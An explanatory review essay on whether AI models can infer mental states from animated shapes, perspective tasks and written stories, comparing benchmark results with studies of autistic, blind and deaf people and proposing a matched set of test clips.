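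Movement style could explain why the mismatch appears, since a written story has no movement to misread. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, autistic viewers should do better with animations by other autistic people. Edey's group had found no such advantage, so Schuster and colleagues expected none. The differences in the new study appeared for ordinary actions as well as mental interactions, so they may reflect how people read movement more than how they read minds.

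A fourth possibility is that the difficulty is in putting an answer into words. Results on the Heider-Simmel film did not depend on verbal IQ, which counts against this. Studies that did not ask for free descriptions have had mixed results. Moessnang and colleagues had 205 autistic and 189 non-autistic people aged 6 to 30 sort the triangle clips into the three conditions by pressing a button. Average accuracy was 0.81 in the autistic group and 0.83 in the non-autistic group. The difference was not statistically significant, and brain activity did not differ either. But in a study of 19 autistic and 18 non-autistic adults, described in The Transmitter's *Animated theory*, the autistic adults had difficulty identifying the triangles' emotions even when given multiple-choice answers.

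The two studies set different tasks. A viewer can sort a clip as "mental interaction" from the general look of the movement, but has to understand the interaction to say how each triangle feels. Replacing descriptions with buttons may therefore have removed both the need for fluent speech and much of the need to infer mental states. When people do better on one test than the other, a single capacity combined with the tests' several other demands explains the difference about as well as two separate capacities do.

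### The Director Task

Zhang and colleagues also gave the nine models that described the triangles the Director Task, which tests whether a model can work out what another person sees and act on it. The task does not involve a false belief.

The model is given a picture of a table with three coloured blocks and a figure, the director, on the far side. A partition hides one block from the director, but the block is visible in the picture. Suppose the blocks are small, medium and large, and the partition hides the large one. If the director says to move the largest block, he must mean the medium one, since he cannot see the large one. Choosing the large block is an egocentric error, because it relies on the model's view of the table instead of the director's.

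Zhang and colleagues used three separate prompts for each of twelve scenes. In one they asked which blocks the director can see, in another they asked which block to move, and in a third they asked both questions in that order.

| Correct answers | Nine models together | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.0 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which blocks the director sees | 71.3% | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
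| Which block to move | 12.0% | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Which block to move, after saying what he sees | 59.3% | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The 12.0 per cent comes almost entirely from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The other eight models moved the correct block once in 96 attempts, when a random choice among three blocks would have been right about 32 times. In 84 of the 96 attempts, they moved the block that the director could not see.

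Poor vision does not explain this well. Zhang and colleagues repeated the task with seven of the models, first without the partition and then with the director on the model's side of the table. In both versions the right choice was the largest or smallest block in the picture. Every model chose it at least 11 times out of 12, so they could evidently compare the blocks and follow the instruction.

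The scores for saying what the director sees may overstate models' ability to reason about his view. When the director stood on the model's side, the partition hid nothing from him, yet Claude Opus 4.7 correctly listed the blocks he could see in only 7 of 12 scenes. Without the partition, it was right every time. Opus may sometimes have treated the partition as a sign that a block was hidden, without working out what the director could see from where he stood.

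Models that said what the director sees and then ignored it made an error like the one in SimpleToM, where models recognised that Mary did not know about the mouldy chips but predicted that she would act as if she did. Asking the models to describe the director's view before choosing sharply raised the scores of several models, but GPT-5.4 still made no correct choice. The models may more often have lacked a reason to consult the director's view than the ability to work it out.

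People make egocentric errors too. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier studies found that typical adults were about 44 percentage points less accurate at choosing the object than at saying what the director sees. The gap was 72 points in children aged seven to nine and 34 in autistic adults. The nine models' average gap was 59 points. Autistic adults had a smaller gap than typical adults on this task, although they score lower on the triangles' mental clips.

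### What the nine models show about carry-over

Zhang and colleagues compared each model's gap on the Director Task with how far its scores on the mental clips were from those of typical adults. On both measures, a larger number means a less adult-like result, so a positive correlation would suggest that success carries over. The rank correlation was slightly negative, at −0.19.

With only nine models, this correlation is almost uninformative. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.8 to 0.6, which includes a strong negative relationship, no relationship and a fairly strong positive one.

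The gap is also a poor measure of skill. Kimi K2.6 correctly said what the director could see in only 5 of 12 scenes and never moved the right block. That left a gap of 42 points between the two, almost the same as that of typical adults. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes, so its gap was zero, and Zhang and colleagues' comparison placed it closer to autistic adults than to typical ones. They acknowledge that this result is an artefact, but the same problem affects their main finding that no model was closest to typical adults on both tasks.

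When the models are ranked by how often they moved the right block after describing the director's view, the correlation with closeness to typical adults on the triangles is about +0.50, calculated from the published scores. This result is no more reliable than the −0.19, because it comes from the same nine models and uses a measure chosen after the results were known. But the difference between the two shows that the −0.19 is weak evidence.

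Even a firm result would apply only to visual perspective and intentions, because Zhang and colleagues leave false beliefs to future work. Knowing what the director can see is one step in knowing what Sally believes, but to follow Sally's story the reader must also remember what she saw earlier and keep that separate from what has changed since.

In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four older OpenAI models a more elaborate Director Task. They presented it both as pictures and as grids of text characters with the same layout. The models did worse with pictures, but the pattern of results across conditions was similar in both versions, so poor vision lowered their scores but does not fully explain their difficulty with the director's perspective.

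### Good at intentions, poor at perspectives

Zhang and colleagues found that nine models could usually say what the director saw but seldom described the intentions in the mental clips. A larger comparison, *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024), seems to show the reverse. Its 37 vision-language models did well on intentions and badly on perspective-taking.

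The test of intentions had 100 questions, each about a single picture, mostly of ambiguous real-life social situations. The test of perspectives used photographs of three or four drink cans with a doll looking at them from another angle, and the models had to work out how the arrangement looked to the doll. It adapts a task by the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which a child has to pick out how a model of three mountains looks to someone sitting elsewhere. Every model beat the 25 per cent expected from guessing on the intentions test, and GPT-4o came close to human accuracy, but none beat the 29 per cent expected from guessing on the perspectives test.

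The contrast with the Director Task arises partly because the studies tested different kinds of perspective-taking. Zhang and colleagues asked which blocks the director could see, while Gao and colleagues asked how the scene looked from the doll's position, which requires mentally rotating the scene. Children can do the first several years before the second.

The two tests of intentions differ even more. A photograph of a social situation shows people, places and objects that often go with particular intentions, and the model may have seen many similar photographs, whereas a triangle offers no such cues. Gao and colleagues note that intentions can be inferred from associations with the context, and that pictures like their social scenes may be more common in training data than laboratory arrangements of cans. Models that rely on such associations would be expected to score high on the photographs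 and low on the triangles. So would models that infer intentions well once they have recognised what is going on, but recognise it much more easily in photographs.

Gao and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between the two abilities across 37 models. That is a better sample than nine, but the result is still weak evidence about whether one capacity underlies both. If every model does badly on perspective-taking, the differences between their scores may be mostly chance, and so would not correlate with scores for the other ability.

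The models scored below chance, which suggests that they systematically reported their own view, as young children do. This is reasonable evidence against the objection that they simply could not see the cans. But a model may see the cans and still be unable to tell which way the doll is facing, so it falls back on its own view. In a related task, Prunty and colleagues found that models struggled to infer a figure's viewing direction from above, and the researchers had to add an arrow to the pictures.

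### Tests that combine shapes and beliefs

No published study appears to have given the same AI models both animated-shape tests and false-belief tests. Scores from separate studies cannot show whether success on one carries over to the other, because the material, the questions and the scoring all differ.

Newer tests partly address this question. *CoMMET* (2026) uses illustrated stories to test seven kinds of mental state, including desires and beliefs, but its characters are people with names and faces rather than shapes. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built GridToM, a set of belief tests that gives vision-language models information from several visual perspectives. They then examined the models' attention heads, components that select which parts of the input to combine, and found that some heads distinguished between the perspectives. Adjusting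 the models along the directions these heads used improved the models' answers.

Researchers could test for carry-over more directly than by comparing scores. They could make the adjustment that improves a model's answers about beliefs, then check whether the same model describes the mental clips better. If it does, without improving similarly on tasks that do not involve minds, that would suggest that the two tests depend on some of the same processes in the model.

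Psychologists have used moving shapes to test whether infants understand false beliefs. Surian and Geraci (2012), in *Where will the triangle look for it?*, showed 17-month-olds animations in which a triangle chased a disc that hid in one of two places. In the false-belief version, the disc moved to the other hiding place while the triangle could not see it. An eye-tracker recorded where the infants looked before the triangle began its search. They tended to look towards the place where the triangle had last seen the disc go, as if they expected the triangle to search there.

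No one had to describe anything or understand a story, so the result cannot be due to fluent speech or familiarity with written versions. The logical problem still applies, because an infant could use the rule that a pursuer goes to where it last faced its target. Schuster and colleagues also mention a debate about whether implicit tests like this are reliable.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) went further in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* by asking adults to infer a belief and a desire together from a single path. The adults see a campus from above, with two parking spots for food trucks. There are three trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), so at least one is always missing. A hungry student can see the nearer spot from where he starts, but a building blocks his view of the farther one.

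In one scenario, the student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns back and goes to the Korean truck. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be in the far spot, even though no Mexican truck appears on the screen.

Inverse planning reaches the same conclusion, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each truck is equally likely to be the student's favourite, and he is equally likely to expect the Mexican truck, the Lebanese truck or nothing in the far spot. If he expects his favourite there, he has a 0.9 chance of walking past the Korean truck. If his favourite is Mexican or Lebanese and he does not expect it there, the chance is 0.1. If his favourite is Korean, the chance is 0.05 whatever he expects.

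| Favourite | Chance of walking past the Korean truck, averaged over what he expects | Chance of turning back on seeing the Lebanese truck | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Lebanese | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Korean | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

The same calculation raises the probability that the student expected the Mexican truck from 0.33 to 0.67. The inferences about his desire and his belief support each other, because expecting the Mexican truck explains the detour only if he wanted Mexican food. Baker and colleagues' full model matched people's ratings better than a version that assumed he already knew where the trucks were, and better than one that relied on cues in his movement. The full model matched ratings of desires more closely than ratings of beliefs. SIMPLE does not infer desires and beliefs jointly.

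### A matched set of clips

The animation shown to infants and the food-truck task both connect movement with belief, but neither alone can distinguish mental-state inference in an AI model from the two alternative explanations. Clips with identical movement but differences in what the agent can see would distinguish them better.

The scene has a left box, a right box and a small room. The little triangle goes into the left box, with the big triangle chasing close behind. The big triangle then enters the room and stays still while the little one slips across to the right box. The big triangle comes out, and the clip stops. The viewer says which box the big triangle will try first, and why.

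In one of the two main versions, the room has solid walls. In the other, a window in the wall facing the boxes gives the big triangle a clear view of the switch. The versions are otherwise identical, including the path and speed of every shape.

| Explanation | Solid walls | Window facing the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-state inference | Left, because it thinks the little one is still there | Right, because it saw the little one move |
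| Narrative template | Left, because the one who leaves the room is always fooled | Left, for the same reason |
| Cue recognition | Whichever box the movement suggests, perhaps the one the little triangle entered last | The same box as before |

A viewer could still answer both versions correctly by using a template that includes windows, or a cue such as "window means right". A third version therefore puts the window in the opposite wall, where it gives no view of the boxes. A viewer who works out what the big triangle could see should answer "left" again, while one who has only learned to respond to windows should still answer "right". Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with a partition that hid nothing, which is a reason to expect that some models would wrongly answer "right" here.

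Testers should count a set as correct only if all three answers are right. A model that always answers "left" gets two clips in three right but no complete sets, and one that guesses gets one set in eight. Swapping the boxes in half of the sets would stop a preference for one side from helping. Testers should also ask the viewer where the window is and which box the little triangle ends up in, so that they don't mistake a failure to see the scene properly for a failure to infer the belief.

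After the prediction, the clip can continue with the big triangle going to the left box in every version. The movement is the same, but the explanation should change. If solid walls hid the switch, the big triangle has made a mistake, but if it had a clear view, it must have some other purpose, such as pretending not to know where the little one is. A viewer who says "it was fooled" both times has not taken into account what the big triangle could see.

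Testers could also write the same sets as short stories in neutral words, without "sees", "thinks" or "chases". Each model would then answer the same question about a belief twice, once from the story and once from the animation. If a model correctly answered the questions about what was on the screen but could infer the belief only from the story, its success with the written version would not have carried over to animated shapes.

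## Whether reading minds requires perception

A model might infer a belief from a written story but not from an animation of the same events. Whether that failure counts against its theory of mind depends on whether reading minds requires perception. Researchers discuss this in terms of perceptual grounding, a connection between a system's concepts and perception of the world, but they use the term for at least three different requirements.

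### Three meanings of grounding

The sensory claim is that a system needs sensory input, and sight in particular, to develop theory of mind. *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children* (Richardson, Saxe and Bedny, 2023) describes three ways sight could help a child. She can learn from her own experience that seeing something is a way to know about it. She can also see how other people react. For example, a man who frowns when he opens a cupboard probably expected to find something else there. And before she can talk, she can make eye contact with people and look at things with them.

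The causal-model claim is that a system needs a model of what people can do and what happens when they do it, whether its input is video, coordinates or text. Ying and colleagues defend a version of this claim in their work on PHASE, arguing that to recognise blocking or helping, a viewer has to understand that agents have goals, that obstacles limit movement and that forces have effects.

The experience claim is that a system needs a body or a social life of its own. *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) argues that people understand actions by drawing on their own bodily experience and internal states. A language model can process the sentence "I'm tired" without ever having been tired. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* attributes a social version of the claim to the psychologist Hobson,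 who traces the understanding of other people to moments when a child and a partner attend to the same thing and each is aware of the other's attention.

Aru, Labash and colleagues argue in *Mind the gap* (2023) that shortcuts can explain many of deep-learning systems' apparent successes, because the tasks have been too narrow. They recommend studying theory of mind in complex, open-ended environments. An agent in such an environment would gain experience of its own, but they recommend it to make shortcuts fail, which is a different reason from the one Kadambi and colleagues give.

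### People born blind

In *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*, Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) scanned the brains of adults blind from birth while they listened to stories. One experiment compared stories about people's beliefs with stories about physical representations, such as photographs. Photographs, like beliefs, can be out of date, so the comparison separates thinking about minds from thinking about anything that might misrepresent the facts. The other experiment used stories about beliefs formed by seeing or hearing, about bodily sensations such as hunger, or about things other than people.

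The blind adults used the same brain regions as sighted adults. These regions responded more to beliefs than to photographs or bodily sensations, and the two groups responded similarly to beliefs based on seeing. Bedny and colleagues conclude that these regions develop through innate factors and through experience that the brain represents abstractly, not tied to one sense. MIT News reports that it is still unclear how much genes and other experience, such as language, each contribute.

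The study is good evidence that adults can have an ordinary theory of mind without ever having seen anything. Research on children suggests that sight still affects how it develops.

Richardson and colleagues describe a 2010 study of 45 blind children aged four to ten and 37 sighted children aged three to six. The false-belief tests used touch or hearing. In one, a child heard a familiar song with an unexpected ending, then had to say what an absent friend would expect to hear. Sighted children reliably passed such tests at 5.1 years and blind children at 6.7, a delay of 1.6 years. But in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) list this study among several that they say found delays of four to seven years, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

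Richardson and colleagues also read 20 short stories to 12 blind and 21 sighted children and asked them about the characters' thoughts and feelings. The blind children did slightly worse. Brain scans of 17 blind and 114 sighted children showed similar patterns of response, but the pattern was weaker in the blind children. The researchers conclude that sight helps theory of mind develop but is not necessary.

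Yang and colleagues gave children two first-order false-belief tests and two harder, second-order ones. Each pair had a maximum score of 4. The legally blind children had some sight, while the totally blind children could at most detect light. The last row, for younger sighted children, comes from the same study:

| Group | Children | Vocabulary score | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
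| Sighted, aged 7 to 10 | 60 | 51.1 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| Legally blind, aged 7 to 10 | 33 | 34.4 | 3.85 | 3.09 |
| Totally blind, aged 7 to 10 | 23 | 33.9 | 3.17 | 2.30 |
| Sighted, aged 6 | 18 | 32.3 | 4.00 | 2.61 |

All 22 totally blind children aged 11 to 14 got full marks. Yang and colleagues argue that language helps blind children catch up, because totally blind children with high vocabulary scores did about as well as sighted ones. That comparison is limited evidence, since every sighted child aged seven to ten got full marks on the first-order tests and vocabulary could not affect their scores.

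The sighted six-year-olds are a useful comparison because their vocabulary scores were close to those of the totally blind children. On the second-order tests, the totally blind group scored 1.67 points below sighted children of the same age but only 0.31 below the six-year-olds. On the first-order tests, it scored 0.83 below both sighted groups. Slower language development might therefore explain much of the delay on the second-order tests but little of it on the first-order tests. The groups were small, though, and the slower language development may itself result from blindness.

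Some researchers attribute the delay to other conditions that accompany blindness. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* cites evidence that it occurs mainly in children whose blindness has neural causes. Such causes cannot fully explain the delay, because Yang and colleagues excluded children whose blindness resulted from brain trauma, a brain tumour, encephalitis or premature birth, and the blind children in Richardson's study had conditions of the eye or optic nerve. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* found no delay, but many of its participants were older children, and Yang and colleagues report that only three of the 24 were totally blind.

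Late access to language seems to do more lasting harm. Richardson and colleagues describe research on deaf children born to parents who did not know sign language. These children develop theory of mind later than both hearing children and deaf children who grow up with sign language, even on tests that use no language. Deaf adults without a sign language still perform differently from others, and they improve as they gain access to one.

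### Understanding sight without seeing

Blind adults also provide a test of the claim that people understand others' mental states only by drawing on similar states of their own. If that were true, someone born blind should have trouble understanding what others see.

*Thinking about Seeing* (Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe, 2014) used brain scans to examine whether reading minds requires perception. Nine people blind from birth and 13 sighted people listened to stories about characters who learned something by seeing or hearing it (described in Scientific American's *A Blind Person Understands The Way A Sighted Friend “Sees” The World*). In both groups, activity in the brain regions for theory of mind carried information about which sense the character had used. With only nine blind participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups.

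Povinelli and Vonk's bucket test for chimpanzees is based on the idea that an animal uses its own experience of seeing to understand what others see. Blind adults must understand this another way, probably partly through what sighted people tell them. A language model could in principle learn about sight from language too.

However, the comparison with a language model is limited, because blind people can hear, touch and move around, and they grow up among other people. They show that theory of mind does not require sight, or first-hand experience of every mental state a person attributes to others. No group of people could show that it can develop in a system without senses, a body or companions.

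### Goals inferred from a description

Evidence for the causal-model claim comes from a program that reads instead of watching. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, combined a language model with inverse planning. They wrote 18 descriptions of a game show in which a contestant, Alice, is trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy. The descriptions came in four types:

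- Trophies are behind locked doors, and any key opens any door.
- A key opens only doors of its own colour.
- A key opens only doors of a different colour.
- There are no doors, and the text gives the trophies' positions and Alice's steps.

Forty-six people read what Alice did first, then rated how likely she was to be heading for each trophy. Each description had 14 to 16 raters.

NIPE works in four stages. GPT-3.5 first translates the sentences into code, so that "the silver trophy is behind a red door" becomes a condition on the layout and a sentence about keys becomes a rule. The program then generates a map that meets those conditions. For each trophy, a planner computes the most efficient way to get there and how probable Alice's actions would be if she wanted it. Finally, NIPE uses Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with a starting assumption that nearer trophies are more likely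 goals.

In one description, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver 3 steps south and the bronze 5 steps south. She walks 4 steps south. NIPE's starting probabilities are inversely proportional to distance, which gives 0.48 for gold, 0.32 for silver and 0.19 for bronze. Suppose, using invented figures, that Alice steps in the best direction 90% of the time and walks past a trophy she wants 5% of the time. The probability of her four steps is then 0.9⁴, or 0.66, if she wants the bronze trophy, and 0.9³ × 0.05, or 0.04, if she wants the silver. If she wants the gold, she has gone the wrong way four times, which is extremely unlikely. The bronze trophy, which started as the least likely, therefore ends with a probability of just over 0.9.

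People and NIPE both chose bronze. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered directly, without the planner, they favoured silver. Alice ends up one step from each of these two trophies, so a reader can't infer her goal from her final distance and has to notice that she has walked past the silver one.

| | Correlation with people's ratings | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| NIPE | 0.927 | 0.877 to 0.953 |
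| GPT-4 answering directly | 0.658 | 0.403 to 0.790 |
| GPT-3.5 answering directly | 0.100 | −0.145 to 0.361 |

GPT-4 matched people well when any key opened any door or when the key and door had to be the same colour. When a key opened only doors of a different colour, its correlation with people was close to zero. In one of these descriptions, the gold and silver trophies are behind a green door, the bronze is behind a red door, and Alice picks up a red key. Under the stated rule she can open only the green door, so she must want gold or silver. A reader who assumes that colours match will conclude that she wants bronze. GPT-4 followed the unusual rule in some descriptions and apparently ignored it in others. On the descriptions with positions and steps, its correlation with people was moderate.

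GPT-3.5's two roles are the most informative part of the experiment. When it answered directly, its ratings were almost unrelated to people's, but its translations were good enough for the planner to match people closely. It could evidently extract the facts from the text but not work out what they implied for someone who wanted a particular trophy.

The comparison was not quite even. When GPT-3.5 translated, it received two or three worked examples and the program discarded invalid code, but when it answered directly, it received only the instructions that people had read. Ying and colleagues also built NIPE's maps and planner for this kind of game. The result shows that an explicit causal model is sufficient here, but it doesn't show that one is necessary, because a language model could learn to do the same computation internally. The GPT-4 version dates from March 2023 and did not reason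 step by step before answering, so a current model might do much better. The game also tests only inferences about goals, because Alice never holds a false belief.

### How much physics is necessary

NIPE has no sensory input, so inferring goals from a description does not require any. But its success supports a broader claim than the one Ying and colleagues make about PHASE. The game has no forces, weights or collisions, and its rule about key colours is not a law of physics. To infer Alice's goal, a reader needs to know which actions are possible and how much effort each one takes.

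Physics matters more when the outcome of an interaction depends on it. In the PHASE clips, an agent may be too weak to move a circle or too large for a gap, and a viewer who ignores this could mistake inability for a lack of interest. For other scenes, Ying and colleagues accept that people may use simple rules instead of simulation, and that any simulation in the brain is probably coarse. They also doubt whether programs like NIPE, which work with symbolic descriptions, could handle continuous movement.

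Sally's story requires little physics. The reader has to know that a marble stays where someone puts it and that Sally cannot see into a room she has left. But a gap in even this basic knowledge can produce a wrong answer. GPT-4, for example, did not infer that a person looking at a transparent container knows what is inside. A causal model for reading minds has to include how people come to know things as well as how objects move.

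### Dots on a moving body

Even with a good causal model, a system that watches a scene must first recognise what is happening in it. Kadambi and colleagues tested this with ActPLD, a set of 228 point-light displays made from recordings of real movement. Each shows people as a few dots at the main joints, without faces, clothes or surroundings. In 158 clips one person does something such as dancing or sweeping the floor, and in 70 two people interact, for instance by shaking hands.

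For each clip, six vision-language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, chose an action or an intention from three options. They also described the clip in their own words, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the description fitted. Two people who did the task averaged over 93 per cent. Across both kinds of answer, the models averaged 34 to 40 per cent on clips of one figure and 29 to 50 per cent on clips of pairs.

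On the multiple-choice questions alone, the models averaged 37.6 per cent on single figures and 35.1 per cent on pairs, where guessing would give 33.3. Kadambi and colleagues write that every model scored above chance, but their table lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29 and 31 per cent on single figures, which is below chance.

Kadambi and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the lack of a body. People know how limbs connect, so they see a walking person, while a model may detect only separate moving dots. But the models received just eight consecutive frames from the middle of each clip, at 128 by 128 pixels. At an ordinary 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second of movement. Many dances would be hard to recognise from so short a clip, even for an observer with a body.

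The early development of this ability in people also casts doubt on the claim that it depends on bodily experience. Kadambi and colleagues cite evidence that newborns are already sensitive to the movement of living things, long before they can walk or dance. People may therefore not need to move a body to know how bodies move. Their suggestions for improving the models include training on sparse displays and on predicting what happens next, neither of which requires a body. The video model that Garcia and Isik adjusted with human judgements also had no body, and it classified relations in the PHASE clips nearly as well as people did.

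### Following the object or repeating the path

A viewer has to recognise an action and also work out the agent's goal. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) tested this by adapting an infant experiment that Amanda Woodward published in 1998. (This is Shimon Ullman, not the author of the altered stories.) A later version of the paper includes models from 2026.

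In half of the 200 videos, an animate actor, such as a girl or a dog, moves to one of two objects. The screen goes grey, and the objects reappear in swapped positions. The viewer chooses between two pictures of what happens next. In one, the actor goes to the same object in its new place, and in the other it goes to the same place, where it finds the other object. An actor with a goal should follow the object. In the other videos, a pendulum knocks an inanimate thing, such as a ball, towards one of the objects. The ball has no goal, so it should take the same path.

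Each of 200 people watched one video. The models saw two frames a second, up to ten frames in all, and judged every video. Guessing would give 50 correct answers out of 100:

| Correct out of 100 | Animate actor (same object) | Inanimate actor (same place) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 81 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 |
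| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 |

Both columns matter, because a viewer who always expects the same path would be right about every ball and wrong about every girl. Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close to this, predicting the same place for 94 of the inanimate actors and 63 of the animate ones. Only Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not differ significantly from people in either column. For Gemini, this is weak evidence that it equals people, because with 100 videos of each kind, even its 12-point shortfall on animate actors is not quite significant.

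Treger and Ullman also asked the models whether each actor was animate, and the models answered correctly 98 per cent of the time on average. Yet five of the eight performed at or below chance when they had to predict where an animate actor would go. They identified the girl as alive but did not use this to predict what she would do, a gap like the one in SimpleToM.

The models may also have missed something simpler, such as which object the actor had reached. Treger and Ullman asked them to name an object in the video but did not ask them this, and a model that had lost track of it could only guess. The high scores are easier to interpret, since they show that some models from 2026 can use a simple moving scene to make a prediction about a goal. But the actors were recognisable pictures of girls and dogs. With plain triangles, a model would have to recognise from movement alone that something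 was acting for a purpose. A model could also predict correctly without attributing a desire, by applying the rule that living things return to the same object.

### Acquiring a concept and using it

These results bear on separate questions. A system might need perception to acquire concepts such as belief and desire, to apply them to a scene, or to count as having them.

Evidence from blindness shows that acquiring the concepts does not require sight, and evidence from deafness suggests that language is more important. Treger and Ullman trained two artificial networks to predict where an actor would go, and gave one of them a label for whether the actor was animate. The label was an arbitrary mark, so the network had to learn what followed from it. With 320 training examples, the network with the label became perfectly accurate, while the other reached about 80 per cent.

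In another experiment, a network first learned to tell the two kinds of actor apart by whether they moved on their own. When it used that distinction to make predictions, it did as well as the network that had received the label from the researchers, so the way it acquired the concept did not affect how well it could use it. The task was very simple, though, and the label divided the actors into exactly the two groups that behaved differently. Learning about beliefs from text is far harder to assess, partly because people who can perceive the world wrote the text.

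A system needs either perception or someone else's description to apply the concepts to a scene. NIPE relies on a written report that Alice walked south, and SIMPLE receives the shapes' exact positions. Neither could use raw video. ActPLD and the frames version of TriangleCOPA suggest that many vision-language models have been poor at perceiving scenes, though the models in both studies are now old and saw very few frames.

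Whether a system counts as having the concepts depends partly on the definition. The usual definition of theory of mind does not require information about behaviour to come from any particular source. A stricter definition could require some connection between the word "angry" and actual anger besides other people's writing. A person born blind relies on others for much of what she knows about colour and sight, but she can question them and compare their answers with what she hears and touches. A model trained only on text cannot make that comparison.

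This stricter requirement is more plausible for some mental states than for others. Someone who has never felt hunger or tiredness may well be missing something about them. It is less clear what first-hand experience would add to understanding that Sally thinks her marble is in the basket. The brain regions that Bedny and colleagues studied responded more to beliefs than to bodily sensations, which suggests that people process the two at least partly separately. If so, a model could understand tiredness poorly and still reason well about beliefs.

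### Failing on silent shapes

A person born blind cannot describe Heider and Simmel's film, but that does not show that she lacks a theory of mind. The same caution applies when a system reasons well about people in stories but fails on silent shapes. The failure shows that the system cannot yet infer mental states by watching, not how well it infers them from words.

A vision-language model does receive the pictures, however, so a lack of visual input can't explain its failure as it would a blind person's. Testers could ask the model to describe where each shape goes and when, without naming any motives. If the description is wrong, the problem lies in perception. If it is right, they could give the model its own description as text and ask why the big triangle moved that way. A correct answer would mean that the model can infer the motive but does not do so when it looks at the pictures.

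A wrong answer would be more damaging, because it would cast doubt on the model's success with stories, whose wording already interprets the movement. A model that can explain behaviour only from such wording relies on the writer for part of the mind-reading. This may not matter much in a system that only answers written questions about people, but a system that has to understand people from video would need to interpret their movements without a writer's help.
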